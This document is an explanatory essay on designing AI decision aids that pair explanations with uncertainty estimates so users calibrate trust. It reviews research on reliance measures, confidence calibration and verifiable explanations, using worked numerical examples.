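# Combining explanation, uncertainty and calibrated trust in the design of AI systems

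## The three-part proposal and its terms

A decision aid is software that gives a person a prediction, classification or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. A radiologist may use one to read scans, an analyst may use one to sort surveillance images, and many people now use language models for much the same purpose. Designers often propose that such a system should also give an explanation, meaning information about why it produced a specific output, and indicate how uncertain that output is. The aim is for users to trust the system as much as it deserves and no more. A system that does both with this aim is called a combined design. An explanation in the form of written reasoning, such as a language model produces, is called a rationale.

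The problem behind the proposal is that users still have to overrule a usually correct aid when it is wrong. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and gets 90 out of 100 right. A user who always follows it also gets 90 right. If the user overrules ten answers at random, nine of them will on average have been correct, and the score falls to 82. Overruling raises the score only if more than half of the rejected answers are wrong, and the user cannot tell from the aid's overall accuracy which answers those are.

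Scattered errors of this kind persist in the best current systems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 prompts that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The test probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary use, since the researchers started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Even so, a user who sees a correct answer cannot safely assume that the model will answer a very similar question correctly.

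### Explanations for what the system has learned, uncertainty for the rest

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, worked out the combined design for military coalition operations, an unusually hard setting. A coalition may form quickly to meet a changing threat. Data arrive faster than anyone can clean and label them, conditions drift away from those in the training data, and adversaries may tamper with what the sensors pick up. The network is slow and unreliable, so analysts use whichever AI services they can reach, some of which belong to other coalition partners.

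Because of that last difficulty, users cannot rely on long experience with an aid to learn when to overrule it. With experience, a user gradually learns the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Users in a coalition operation have no time for this, and the boundary shifts as the data change. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the system itself has to communicate its limits quickly enough for the user to adjust trust from one case to the next. They call this process rapid trust calibration.

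Under the proposal, the system should communicate explanations and uncertainty estimates. Explanations give the user access to what the system has learned and how it uses this to produce an output, while uncertainty estimates cover what it has not learned.

The argument for explanations starts from a mismatch of objectives. Developers train a vision model to name types of vehicle, but the analyst wants to know how dangerous an enemy force is. Two vehicles with very different capabilities may look alike, and the model, which uses only images, may confuse them more often than others. An explanation that marks the relevant visual features could reveal this confusion, as well as biases from flawed training data that nobody noticed before deployment. The argument for uncertainty estimates is that much of the input during an operation will be unlike the training data, and a model can label such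 input just as it does any other.

### The vehicle classifier

Tomsett and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with an analyst who monitors enemy activity through remote sensors. One sensor is a camera that feeds a neural network trained on example images to distinguish types of enemy vehicle. When the network labels a vehicle, the analyst looks at the explanation and finds that the label depended on the vehicle's camouflage pattern. The analyst knows, though the model's developers may not have, that the enemy uses several patterns and does not reserve any of them for one type of vehicle. Camouflage is therefore poor evidence of type, and the analyst infers that the label may be wrong.

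The explanation shows only that the label may be wrong. A network that relies on camouflage can still be right about a given vehicle, so it is sensible to check the label by other means. The example also depends on the analyst having information that the model lacked. An analyst who believed that each vehicle type had its own camouflage pattern would have taken the same explanation as a good reason to accept the label.

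Later the network classifies another vehicle, this time with high epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a model's lack of knowledge. The enemy has started using a new camouflage pattern that the analyst has not heard of and that is absent from the training data. The high uncertainty is a warning not to trust the label.

In this second case, an explanation alone could mislead. The network maps every image to a position in an internal feature space, but training gives meaning only to the regions where training images fell. An unfamiliar image still gets a position and a label, and an explanation method will still produce an explanation, but of a position that has no meaning. That explanation may look confused, which would at least alert the analyst, or it may look ordinary.

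An uncertainty estimate alone might also have failed in the first case, since both the vehicle and its pattern could have been familiar to the model. It might have worked, though, because a new combination of familiar features can raise epistemic uncertainty, as Tomsett and colleagues note. The argument for combining the two signals is that each can catch an error that the other misses. The example is a thought experiment, which its inventors call "somewhat contrived and overly simplified", and it shows only that such cases are possible. They expect the pattern to carry over to medicine, where a radiologist could compare the system's reasons with expert knowledge and could learn from high epistemic uncertainty that the training data did not cover patients like this one.

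### Uncertainty as transparency, and its two kinds

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, reached a similar position through work on algorithmic transparency, which means exposing information about a model's behaviour to the people who build it, use it or are affected by it. They argue that uncertainty information is a form of transparency in its own right and complements explanation, which researchers had mostly equated with transparency. A reason for a prediction may not let anyone judge whether the prediction is wrong, or whether the model has enough information for the task. Their running example is a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer. If young patients are rare in the training data, the tool will tend to make more errors on them, and the shortage will show up as epistemic uncertainty. A doctor could take that uncertainty into account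 for an individual patient, and a developer could use it to decide which data to collect next. The argument holds only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate, since inaccurate ones give people false information about the model.

Both papers separate epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself and which more data would not remove. A coin toss is the standard example. In the vehicle task, an image of a familiar kind that lacks the features needed to tell two types apart should produce high aleatoric uncertainty, and an image unlike any in the training set should produce high epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters in practice because more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, whereas a doctor faced with aleatoric uncertainty may need a different, more reliable test.

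The distinction is less firm than these definitions suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that established definitions contradict one another in very small examples. For instance, a model may have to estimate the probability of a yes when the data have left only two candidates, 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it is defined by how many candidates remain. They also report that Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between estimates of the two kinds across a wide range of methods. An interface with one gauge for each kind may therefore show much the same quantity twice.

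Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data *could* reduce, provided the data come from the right inputs. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions of input. All the training data come from region 0, while a hidden bit *J* determines the answer in region 1. The labels in region 0 are fair coin flips that carry no information about *J*, so the answer in region 1 remains uncertain by one full bit however much data from region 0 arrives. A single observation from region 1 removes that uncertainty. None of it is aleatoric, since anyone who knew *J* would know the answer. Similarly, more images of vehicles in the old camouflage patterns may not reduce a classifier's uncertainty about the new pattern if it was not trained on that pattern.

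### Trust and reliance

The goal of the combined design comes from research on automation that predates modern machine learning. The usual reference is Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, *Trust in automation*. They begin with two accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Lee and See adopted the terms misuse, for the first kind of failure, and disuse, for the second. Researchers who study AI advice now use the terms overreliance, for following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance, for rejecting it when it is right.

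Lee and See's main conceptual step was to separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Tomsett and colleagues narrow trust to the user's belief that the system's output is correct or useful for the task at hand. Reliance is whether the user follows the output, for whatever reason. The two often go together, but an operator may trust a system and have no time to engage it, or may distrust it and have no alternative. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

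A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot settle whether people use a system well. Raees and Papangelis (2026) start their review of the field, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, from this point. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Agreement alone does not show appropriate reliance, because a user who agrees with the system may have reached the same answer independently or may be accepting everything. Appropriate reliance matters because it makes complementary performance possible, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. A formal test of good reliance also needs a model of the decision and of how serious each kind of error is.

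### Trust calibration and confidence calibration

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, in general or on a given case. Trust calibration is the process by which a user's trust comes to match the system's trustworthiness. High trust is neither good nor bad in itself, because what matters is whether it fits the system, and the first design advice in Lee and See's list is to aim for appropriate trust, "not greater trust". *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that monitors trust while a system is in use, defines the gap as Δ = *H* − *M*, where *H* is an estimate of the user's trust and *M* is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness at the same moment. If Δ is greater than a chosen threshold τ, the user trusts the system too much. If Δ is less than −τ, the user trusts it too little. Anything in between counts as well calibrated. A riskier task calls for a smaller τ. The formula's accuracy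 depends on both estimates, and neither trust nor trustworthiness is easy to observe.

Confidence calibration, by contrast, is a property of the model alone. Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, the estimated probability that the output is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) defines a model as calibrated when roughly 80% of the decisions to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks had become more accurate over the previous decade but were no longer well calibrated.

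A model's confidence can be calibrated without its users' trust being calibrated, and vice versa. If one patient in ten has a disease, a model that declares every patient healthy with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence score is useless, because it is the same for the nine patients the model gets right and the one it gets wrong. This is why Bhatt and colleagues call calibration "orthogonal to accuracy". Conversely, someone who has worked for years with an overconfident system may have learned to discount its scores and trust it about as much as it deserves.

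Case-by-case trust requires scores that differ between good and bad outputs, and a user whose trust changes with those scores. Lee and See define resolution as how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and temporal specificity as how closely it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Rapid trust calibration requires a high degree of both. A user whose trust always matches the system's average accuracy is well calibrated in general but doesn't know which outputs to reject.

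Confidence scores also allow abstention, in which the system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Bhatt and colleagues describe a diagnostic tool that calls in a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance that it is wrong. If the tool is underconfident, it wastes the doctor's time on cases it had right, and if it is overconfident, it issues unreliable diagnoses without calling the doctor.

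### Three assumptions

The combined design works only if the signals are accurate, users can read them, and users act on them. Tomsett and colleagues treat all three conditions as open research problems, and these have remained contested since.

On accuracy, they say that reliable methods for producing explanations and uncertainty estimates must come first, and that neither problem is fully solved. Some techniques for explaining neural networks fail basic sanity checks. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard even to evaluate, since they depend heavily on assumptions made before any data arrive. One common method estimates epistemic uncertainty by training several networks separately and measuring how much they disagree. Young proves that under one kind of training, this disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty stays positive. A classifier that used such an estimate could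 label the vehicle in the new camouflage without any warning, leaving an analyst who had learned to rely on warnings worse off than one who had never had them.

People can still misread the signals. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey of statistical skills in Germany and the United States in which 20% of participants could not say whether 1%, 5% or 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Experts can also go wrong when a display doesn't suit the task. If a tool shows 95% intervals around its estimate of a cancer's stage, the intervals for many healthy patients may extend into early-stage disease. Doctors could then decide that the tool is too vague to use and always override it, so correct intervals would lead to underreliance.

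A user may also read a signal correctly but not act on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output in place of one's own judgment, encourages overreliance. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard algorithms that perform better than people, encourages underreliance. Explanations and uncertainty estimates supply information, which may not be what the user lacks. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) lists two other ways to improve the calibration of trust, interfaces that prompt or force the user to think and training in the system's limits.

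Researchers also disagree about whether following or rejecting an output is the right thing to ask of users. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes treating AI-assisted decisions mainly as a problem of trust calibration, and favors a process in which people and tools uncover and contest uncertainties together. In the first vehicle case, communication runs only from the system to the analyst. Having seen that the label rests on camouflage, the analyst can distrust it but cannot tell the system that camouflage is poor evidence, so the system may well make the same mistake with the next vehicle. Tomsett and colleagues saw this gap, and their long-term goal was a system that is "both explainable and tellable".

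## A decision model of calibrated trust

A user who wants as many correct answers as possible should follow the AI on each case where it is more likely than the user to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call reliance that fits this rule strategy-graded. The more common definition, which they call outcome-graded, counts reliance as appropriate if the user accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. They object that this definition depends on luck. Suppose two loan applications contain identical information, and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded definition, accepting the first prediction was appropriate and accepting the second was not, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

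How much the rule helps depends on what the user knows about each case. A user who knows only the AI's past accuracy and their own will always follow whichever has the better record, so they can never do better than that one alone. A user whose estimates vary from case to case can do better. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an experienced photographer usually leaves the exposure to the camera but overrides it in snow, where automatic exposure often goes wrong. Similarly, a user who knows that an AI rarely gives false positives may accept its positive results without much thought and scrutinize only the negative ones.

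### A worked example

Suppose an AI and a person each answer the same 100 questions. The AI is 90% confident in 60 of its answers and 60% confident in the other 40. Its confidence is calibrated, so 54 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 are correct. The person correctly answers 70% of the questions in each group.

Always relying on the AI gives 54 + 24 = 78 correct answers, and never relying on it gives 70. Under the rule, the user follows the AI on the confident cases, where it is 90% accurate and the user is 70% accurate, and ignores it on the doubtful ones, where its accuracy drops to 60%. This gives 54 + 28 = 82 correct answers, more than always or never relying on the AI.

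A user who also relies on the AI 60% of the time, but picks the cases at random, has an expected score of 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 70 = 74.8. This user relies on the AI exactly as often as the rule recommends, yet does worse than someone who always follows the AI, so the right amount of reliance is not enough. Overruling a confident answer is also a worse mistake than following a doubtful one, since it loses 0.2 correct answers on average rather than 0.1.

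Explanations can raise or lower the number of correct answers. Suppose they expose 3 of the 6 confident errors to a user who otherwise follows the rule. The user falls back on their own judgment in those three cases and gets 70% of them right, a gain of 2.1 correct answers. This assumes the user does no worse than usual on questions the AI gets wrong. If both tend to get the same questions wrong, the gain is smaller. But explanations may also make doubtful answers look better than they are. If they lead the user to follow the AI on 20 of the 40 doubtful cases, the user gets 12 of those right instead of 14, a loss of 2.

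The final score is 82.1, almost the same as without explanations. The explanations helped in some cases and did nearly as much harm in others, so an experimenter who compared only the final scores would wrongly conclude that they had no effect. If the AI had been right on only half of the doubtful cases, the same persuasion would have led to 4 fewer correct answers.

### Relying too much and telling cases apart

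The random user and the blind follower both fall short of 82, but for different reasons. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to separate these reasons. It starts from two experimental findings that seem to conflict. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people rely on it too much. Both can be true if people rely on the AI about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases.

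The framework compares the actual user with an imaginary rational one, who sees both answers and all the information about the case, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. It uses four scores:

- *R*₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and never following it.
- *R*, the benchmark, is what the rational user would score by choosing the better answer case by case.
- *R*ᵐ is what the rational user would score if forced to rely on the AI as often as the actual user does, but free to choose the cases.
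- *B* is what the actual user scores.

The difference Δ = *R* − *R*₀ is the most that the person and the AI can gain by working together. Guo and colleagues define reliance loss as (*R* − *R*ᵐ)/Δ, the share of that gain lost by relying on the AI too much or too little. They define discrimination loss as (*R*ᵐ − *B*)/Δ, the share lost by not distinguishing cases where the AI would do better from cases where the person would.

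In the worked example, if the AI's confidence is the only information available, *R*₀ is 78, *R* is 82 and Δ is 4. Guo and colleagues measure how often people rely on the AI only over cases where the two answers differ, but this example uses all 100 cases to keep the arithmetic simple. A rational user who had to rely on the AI 60 times would choose the 60 confident cases and score 82. The random user therefore has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of (82 − 74.8)/4 = 1.8. A loss above 1 means this user would have done better by following the AI every time. The blind follower relies on the AI in every case, so *R*ᵐ and *B* are both 78, which gives a discrimination loss of 0 and a reliance loss of 1.

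It might be enough to tell the blind follower that the AI is less reliable than they think, but the random user needs information that differs between good and bad outputs.

Both losses are measured in points of score rather than as the distance between a user's reliance rate and the ideal rate, because that distance may hardly affect the score. If the AI and the person are about equally likely to be right, every reliance rate gives a similar score.

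Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyze published experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better than they were that *R* was barely higher than *R*₀. Even perfect use of both answers would have added little, so the experiment could not show whether a display helps people to complement an AI. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest, participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The two groups had about the same overall accuracy, so comparing accuracy alone had not revealed these differences. In a third experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss.

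In this framework, explanations have no value to the rational user, because they are derived from the case and the AI's output, and the rational user already makes perfect use of both. Real users make imperfect use of them, so an explanation can help them notice what they would have missed. In the worked example, the explanations that exposed three errors were useful only because the user had overlooked the evidence of those errors. The value of an explanation therefore depends on the person who reads it and cannot be predicted from the model of the rational user.

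The framework allows only a choice between the AI's answer and the person's, so it does not suit numerical estimates, where people often settle on a value in between. Researchers also cannot tell from a high discrimination loss alone whether users misjudge the AI or themselves.

### When calibrated confidence is not enough

The rule worked in the example because the person was right 70% of the time on both kinds of question. Suppose instead that the person gets 56 of the AI's 60 confident cases right, but only 14 of its 40 doubtful ones. The person is still right in 70 of the 100 cases, so if they claim 70% confidence every time, both they and the AI are perfectly calibrated. Yet following whichever of the two is more confident now gives 54 correct answers from the AI and 14 from the person. The total of 68 is lower than either gets alone.

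*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into yes-or-no answers can, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party. The theorem does not show that such situations are common, but it does mean that calibration alone cannot guarantee that combining two judgments is safe. One also has to know something about how the two parties' errors are related. One arrangement that does come with guarantees is for one party to step in only when the other makes an obvious error.

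In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that users respond sensibly to confidence. For example, if a doctor would treat a patient at given levels of her own and the AI's confidence that treatment will help, she would also treat at higher levels. The paper proves that, even if the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, it can be impossible for any such user to make the best decisions.

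The table shows how this can happen, using the smallest construction in their proof with illustrative numbers. Each percentage is the share of patients in that group who would benefit from a treatment, and the six groups are equally large.

| Doctor's own confidence | AI confidence 40% | AI confidence 50% | AI confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | no patients |
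| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is calibrated. For example, the patients to whom it gives 40% fall into three groups by the doctor's confidence, in which 20%, 20% and 80% benefit, for an average of 40%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 20% of her low-confidence patients benefit, 50% of her medium ones and 60% of her high ones. If treating a patient needlessly is as bad as failing to treat one who would benefit, the best policy is to treat only the three groups in which 80% benefit, which is the right decision for 80% of patients. But the doctor would then have to treat patients when the AI's confidence is 50% and her own is medium, and not treat them when the AI's is 50% and her own is high. A doctor who never treats less when confidence is higher can be right for at most 70% of patients.

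The AI's 50% is an average over two very different groups. The doctor can tell them apart, perhaps because she has examined the patients, but the AI cannot.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose human-aligned calibration as a remedy. The AI's confidence must be calibrated, and when both its confidence and the user's rise or stay the same, the true probability must not fall by more than some small amount α. They prove that a sensible user then has a policy that falls short of the best possible one by an amount proportional to α. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI's confidence separately for each level of the user's confidence, using a technique from fairness research called multicalibration. In the table, the AI would then show the highly confident doctor 80%, 20% and 80% instead of 40%, 50% and 80%. She could treat whenever the figure is above 50%, and would be right for 80%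 of patients.

The practical drawback is that the system has to ask users how confident they are before it shows its own confidence, and developers need enough past decisions at every level of user confidence.

Some evidence suggests that alignment helps, but the measured benefit of the remedy is small. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) analyzed existing data on four tasks. AI advice improved people's judgments in all four, but people with advice outperformed the AI alone only at recognizing US cities in photographs, the task with the best alignment. Because the tasks also differed in other ways, the researchers advised caution in interpreting this result.

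Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment with 703 participants, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence that it was red, and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. Participants who started with the worse guess switched to the better one more often in the well-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points. The biased cards also changed what participants knew, so this difference may not be due to alignment alone.

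Another group provided a cleaner test. Its members saw cards biased in the same way as those shown to the worst-aligned group, but received recalibrated AI confidence. Recalibration reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but people made the better final guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The researchers suggest that finer recalibration might do more, though they did not test this.

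The rule also requires users to judge their own chance of being right. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practiced making probability judgments with an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Different groups saw its predictions with differently scaled probabilities, and everyone then took a test without the AI. The paper concludes that a display optimized for the model's calibration is not necessarily the best one for human learning. A designer may therefore have to choose between improving the user's current decision and improving later ones made without the AI.

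### Measures of appropriate reliance

Experimenters cannot observe a user's subjective probabilities, so they measure the user's decisions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two simple measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight report the agreement fraction and eight report the switch fraction.

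Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right. Suppose that each question in the worked example has only two possible answers, and that the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's. The two will then disagree on about 39 of the 100 questions. A user who follows the rule switches to the AI's answer in 53% of these disagreements, and so agrees with it on 82% of all questions. A user who switched in a random 53% of disagreements would score the same on both measures, but would get 74 questions right instead of the 82 that the rule achieves.

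*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that take correctness into account. Participants first decide alone, then see the AI's advice and decide again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong initial decision and correct AI advice in which the person switches to the correct answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a correct initial decision and wrong AI advice in which the person keeps the correct answer. Agreement alone does not show reliance, so the measures require the initial decision and exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start.

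In the worked example, the AI can correct the person in 23.4 cases on average and mislead them in 15.4. The four strategies compare as follows.

| Strategy | Correct out of 100 | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Always follow it | 78 | 100% | 0% |
| Follow it in a random 60% of cases | 74.8 | 60% | 40% |
| Follow it only when it is confident | 82 | 69% | 73% |

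The two measures distinguish strategies that a single rate would conflate. But both are based on outcomes, so a user would have to know who is right in every disagreement to score 100% on both. The user in the last row makes the best possible use of the confidence scores and still falls well short. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this by calling 100% on both a theoretical goal, because nobody can detect errors that follow no pattern. A RAIR of 69% therefore does not by itself indicate poor judgment.

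Relying on an AI perfectly does not guarantee a good result either. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let them see exactly when it is right. Both rely on the AI perfectly, but one improves only from 80% accuracy to 82%, and the other from 50% to 55%.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. For some participants, the system highlighted the words that had most influenced its output. These explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. The researchers concluded that the explanations had not simply made people rely on the AI more in general. That conclusion is stronger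 than the data support, because a non-significant fall does not show that there was no fall, and the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But a direct test found no detectable difference between how explanations affected people's willingness to follow correct advice and how they affected willingness to follow incorrect advice. If most advice is correct, people can raise their appropriate-reliance score by following all advice more often, without judging it any better. The paper therefore warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

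Researchers now use similar measures for language models. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses the same two-stage procedure, but classifies each decision by whether following the model's advice would have improved the participant's performance. This classification also works for tasks where some wrong answers are better than others.

### Decisions without a settled answer

These calculations all assume that a correct answer exists and that everyone agrees on what the decision is about. Benk and Sokol, in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions don't meet these assumptions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision aid recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's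 trust matched the tool's trustworthiness, but that match is little evidence of whether the decision was a good one.

Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration rests on three assumptions: that there is some way to establish whether an output was correct, that the standard for judging the AI is stable, and that the decision itself is already defined. These assumptions hold in what decision theorists call small worlds, where all the options and possible consequences are known. But advice may change what a person wants, and the hard part of a decision may be working out the options and goals. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Relying on a tool is only one possible strategy, and measuring reliance does not show whether it was the right one. Benk and Sokol direct this criticism at Guo and colleagues, whose framework they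 believe works only once the decision problem is settled.

One reply is that the assumptions of decision theory are at least explicit, so anyone can check whether they hold. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can fault people's decisions in an experiment only if they specify the possible states of the world, how the displayed information relates to them, the available actions and how each action will be scored. Participants must also know enough of this to work out the best choice. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flawed human judgment, only 10 met this standard. In the others, participants who seemed to rely on the AI badly may have been pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

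The decision-theoretic account also requires less knowledge of the correct answer than the objection suggests. Hullman and colleagues would not fault someone for carrying an umbrella on a day that turned out dry, if the forecast made it the better choice. A user needs only probabilities when deciding, though somebody must eventually learn enough correct answers to check that those probabilities are accurate. The account also fits the hiker's case. The tool compared the paths by length, but the hiker also cared about getting home unhurt. If the scoring includes injury, following the shortest path into a storm may well have been a bad choice even before the fall.

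This answers the charge of hidden assumptions, but not the whole objection. Somebody still has to think of including injury in the scoring, and neither a calibrated confidence score nor any measure of reliance will prompt them to. Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems, so the remaining disagreement is about how many real decisions are well defined. Sorting hotel reviews clearly is, but choosing a medical treatment may be well defined only after doctor and patient have worked out what the patient wants from it.

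## What explanations add and when they mislead

How far an explanation helps users catch the AI's errors depends on what they can check with it.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution divides a model's output among the features of the input according to how much each contributed. The result is usually a bar chart for tabular data and highlighting for text or images. Lundberg and Lee introduced a popular method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), in 2017. It takes the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output, and splits that difference among the features.

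Suppose a model estimates the probability that a used car is worth more than $15,000. Its average output over all cars is 50%. For one particular car, the average output is 60% given only its low mileage, 70% given only its recent year of manufacture, and 90% given both. Low mileage adds 10 percentage points if it comes first (from 50% to 60%) and 20 if it comes second (from 70% to 90%). Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 15 points. The year adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 25. The two SHAP values add up to the 40 points between 50% and 90%.

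With more features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is the average of *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) over every possible order of the features. Here *S* is the set of features that come before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output given only those features. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so programs use shortcuts or estimate the average from a sample.

A user can use SHAP values to check whether the model relied on sensible features. If the car's color had a large value, for example, the user would have reason to doubt the output. But the values describe only the model. They would be the same if the car were really worth $5,000, so they cannot confirm that the answer is right.

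A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with 30,000 more miles, the model would have put this car below $15,000". The user can check whether that change ought to matter and get some idea of how close the case was to the threshold, but this too is information only about the model.

Explanations by example show similar past cases, often with their outcomes. A buyer who sees what five similar cars sold for can check whether those cars resemble the one for sale in the ways that matter and whether their prices agree. The prices are evidence about the market itself, though the model may have picked the cars without accounting for something important, such as accident damage.

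A user can check the claims and reasoning steps in a rationale one by one, but some are much easier to check than others. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that both highlight text. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives Ulm as his birthplace, so the user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. In the other, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in its opening sentences. The reviewer later calls the film terrible, so a user who reads only the highlights will accept a wrong answer.

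### Checking instead of redoing

Fok and Weld argue from such cases that explanations can help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions of problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding out whether the points of a network can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points match may require searching a vast number of colorings, but checking a proposed coloring only requires looking at each link once. Tracing a given path through a maze is likewise much quicker than finding one. A failed check may not show that the answer is wrong, since a path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution.

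Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments and judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people also did better when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which weakens the evidence that explanations help when they allow verification.

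Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea that overreliance is a choice people make by weighing effort against the risk of a mistake. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, while checking it or solving the task alone does. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than redoing the task. They suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

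As an invented example, suppose an AI that solves mazes is right 80% of the time, and each mistake is as bad for the user as losing 10 minutes. Accepting every answer then loses the user 2 minutes per maze on average. If a hard maze takes 5 minutes to solve, a user without an explanation does best to accept the answer. Now suppose the AI highlights its path, and the user can check it in half a minute and solves the maze only if the path is wrong. This takes 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 minutes on average, so checking is now the best choice. If the explanation took 3 minutes to check, the total would be 4 minutes, and the user would do better to accept every answer. If the maze takes only half a minute to solve, the user may as well ignore the AI.

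Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with a total of 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits a maze led to, and participants then gave their own answer. The AI was right in 80% of mazes, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, the path in its explanation always went through a wall.

In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze and half saw only its suggestion. On hard 50-by-50 mazes, those who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and gave more correct answers. On easy 10-by-10 mazes, the researchers found no difference. They had also expected a benefit on medium mazes, but the data were inconclusive.

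The second study provides the most direct evidence for the role of effort. Its 170 new participants received the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which gave the same information as the highlighted path and differed only in the effort needed to use it. They accepted wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as often as people who had no explanation.

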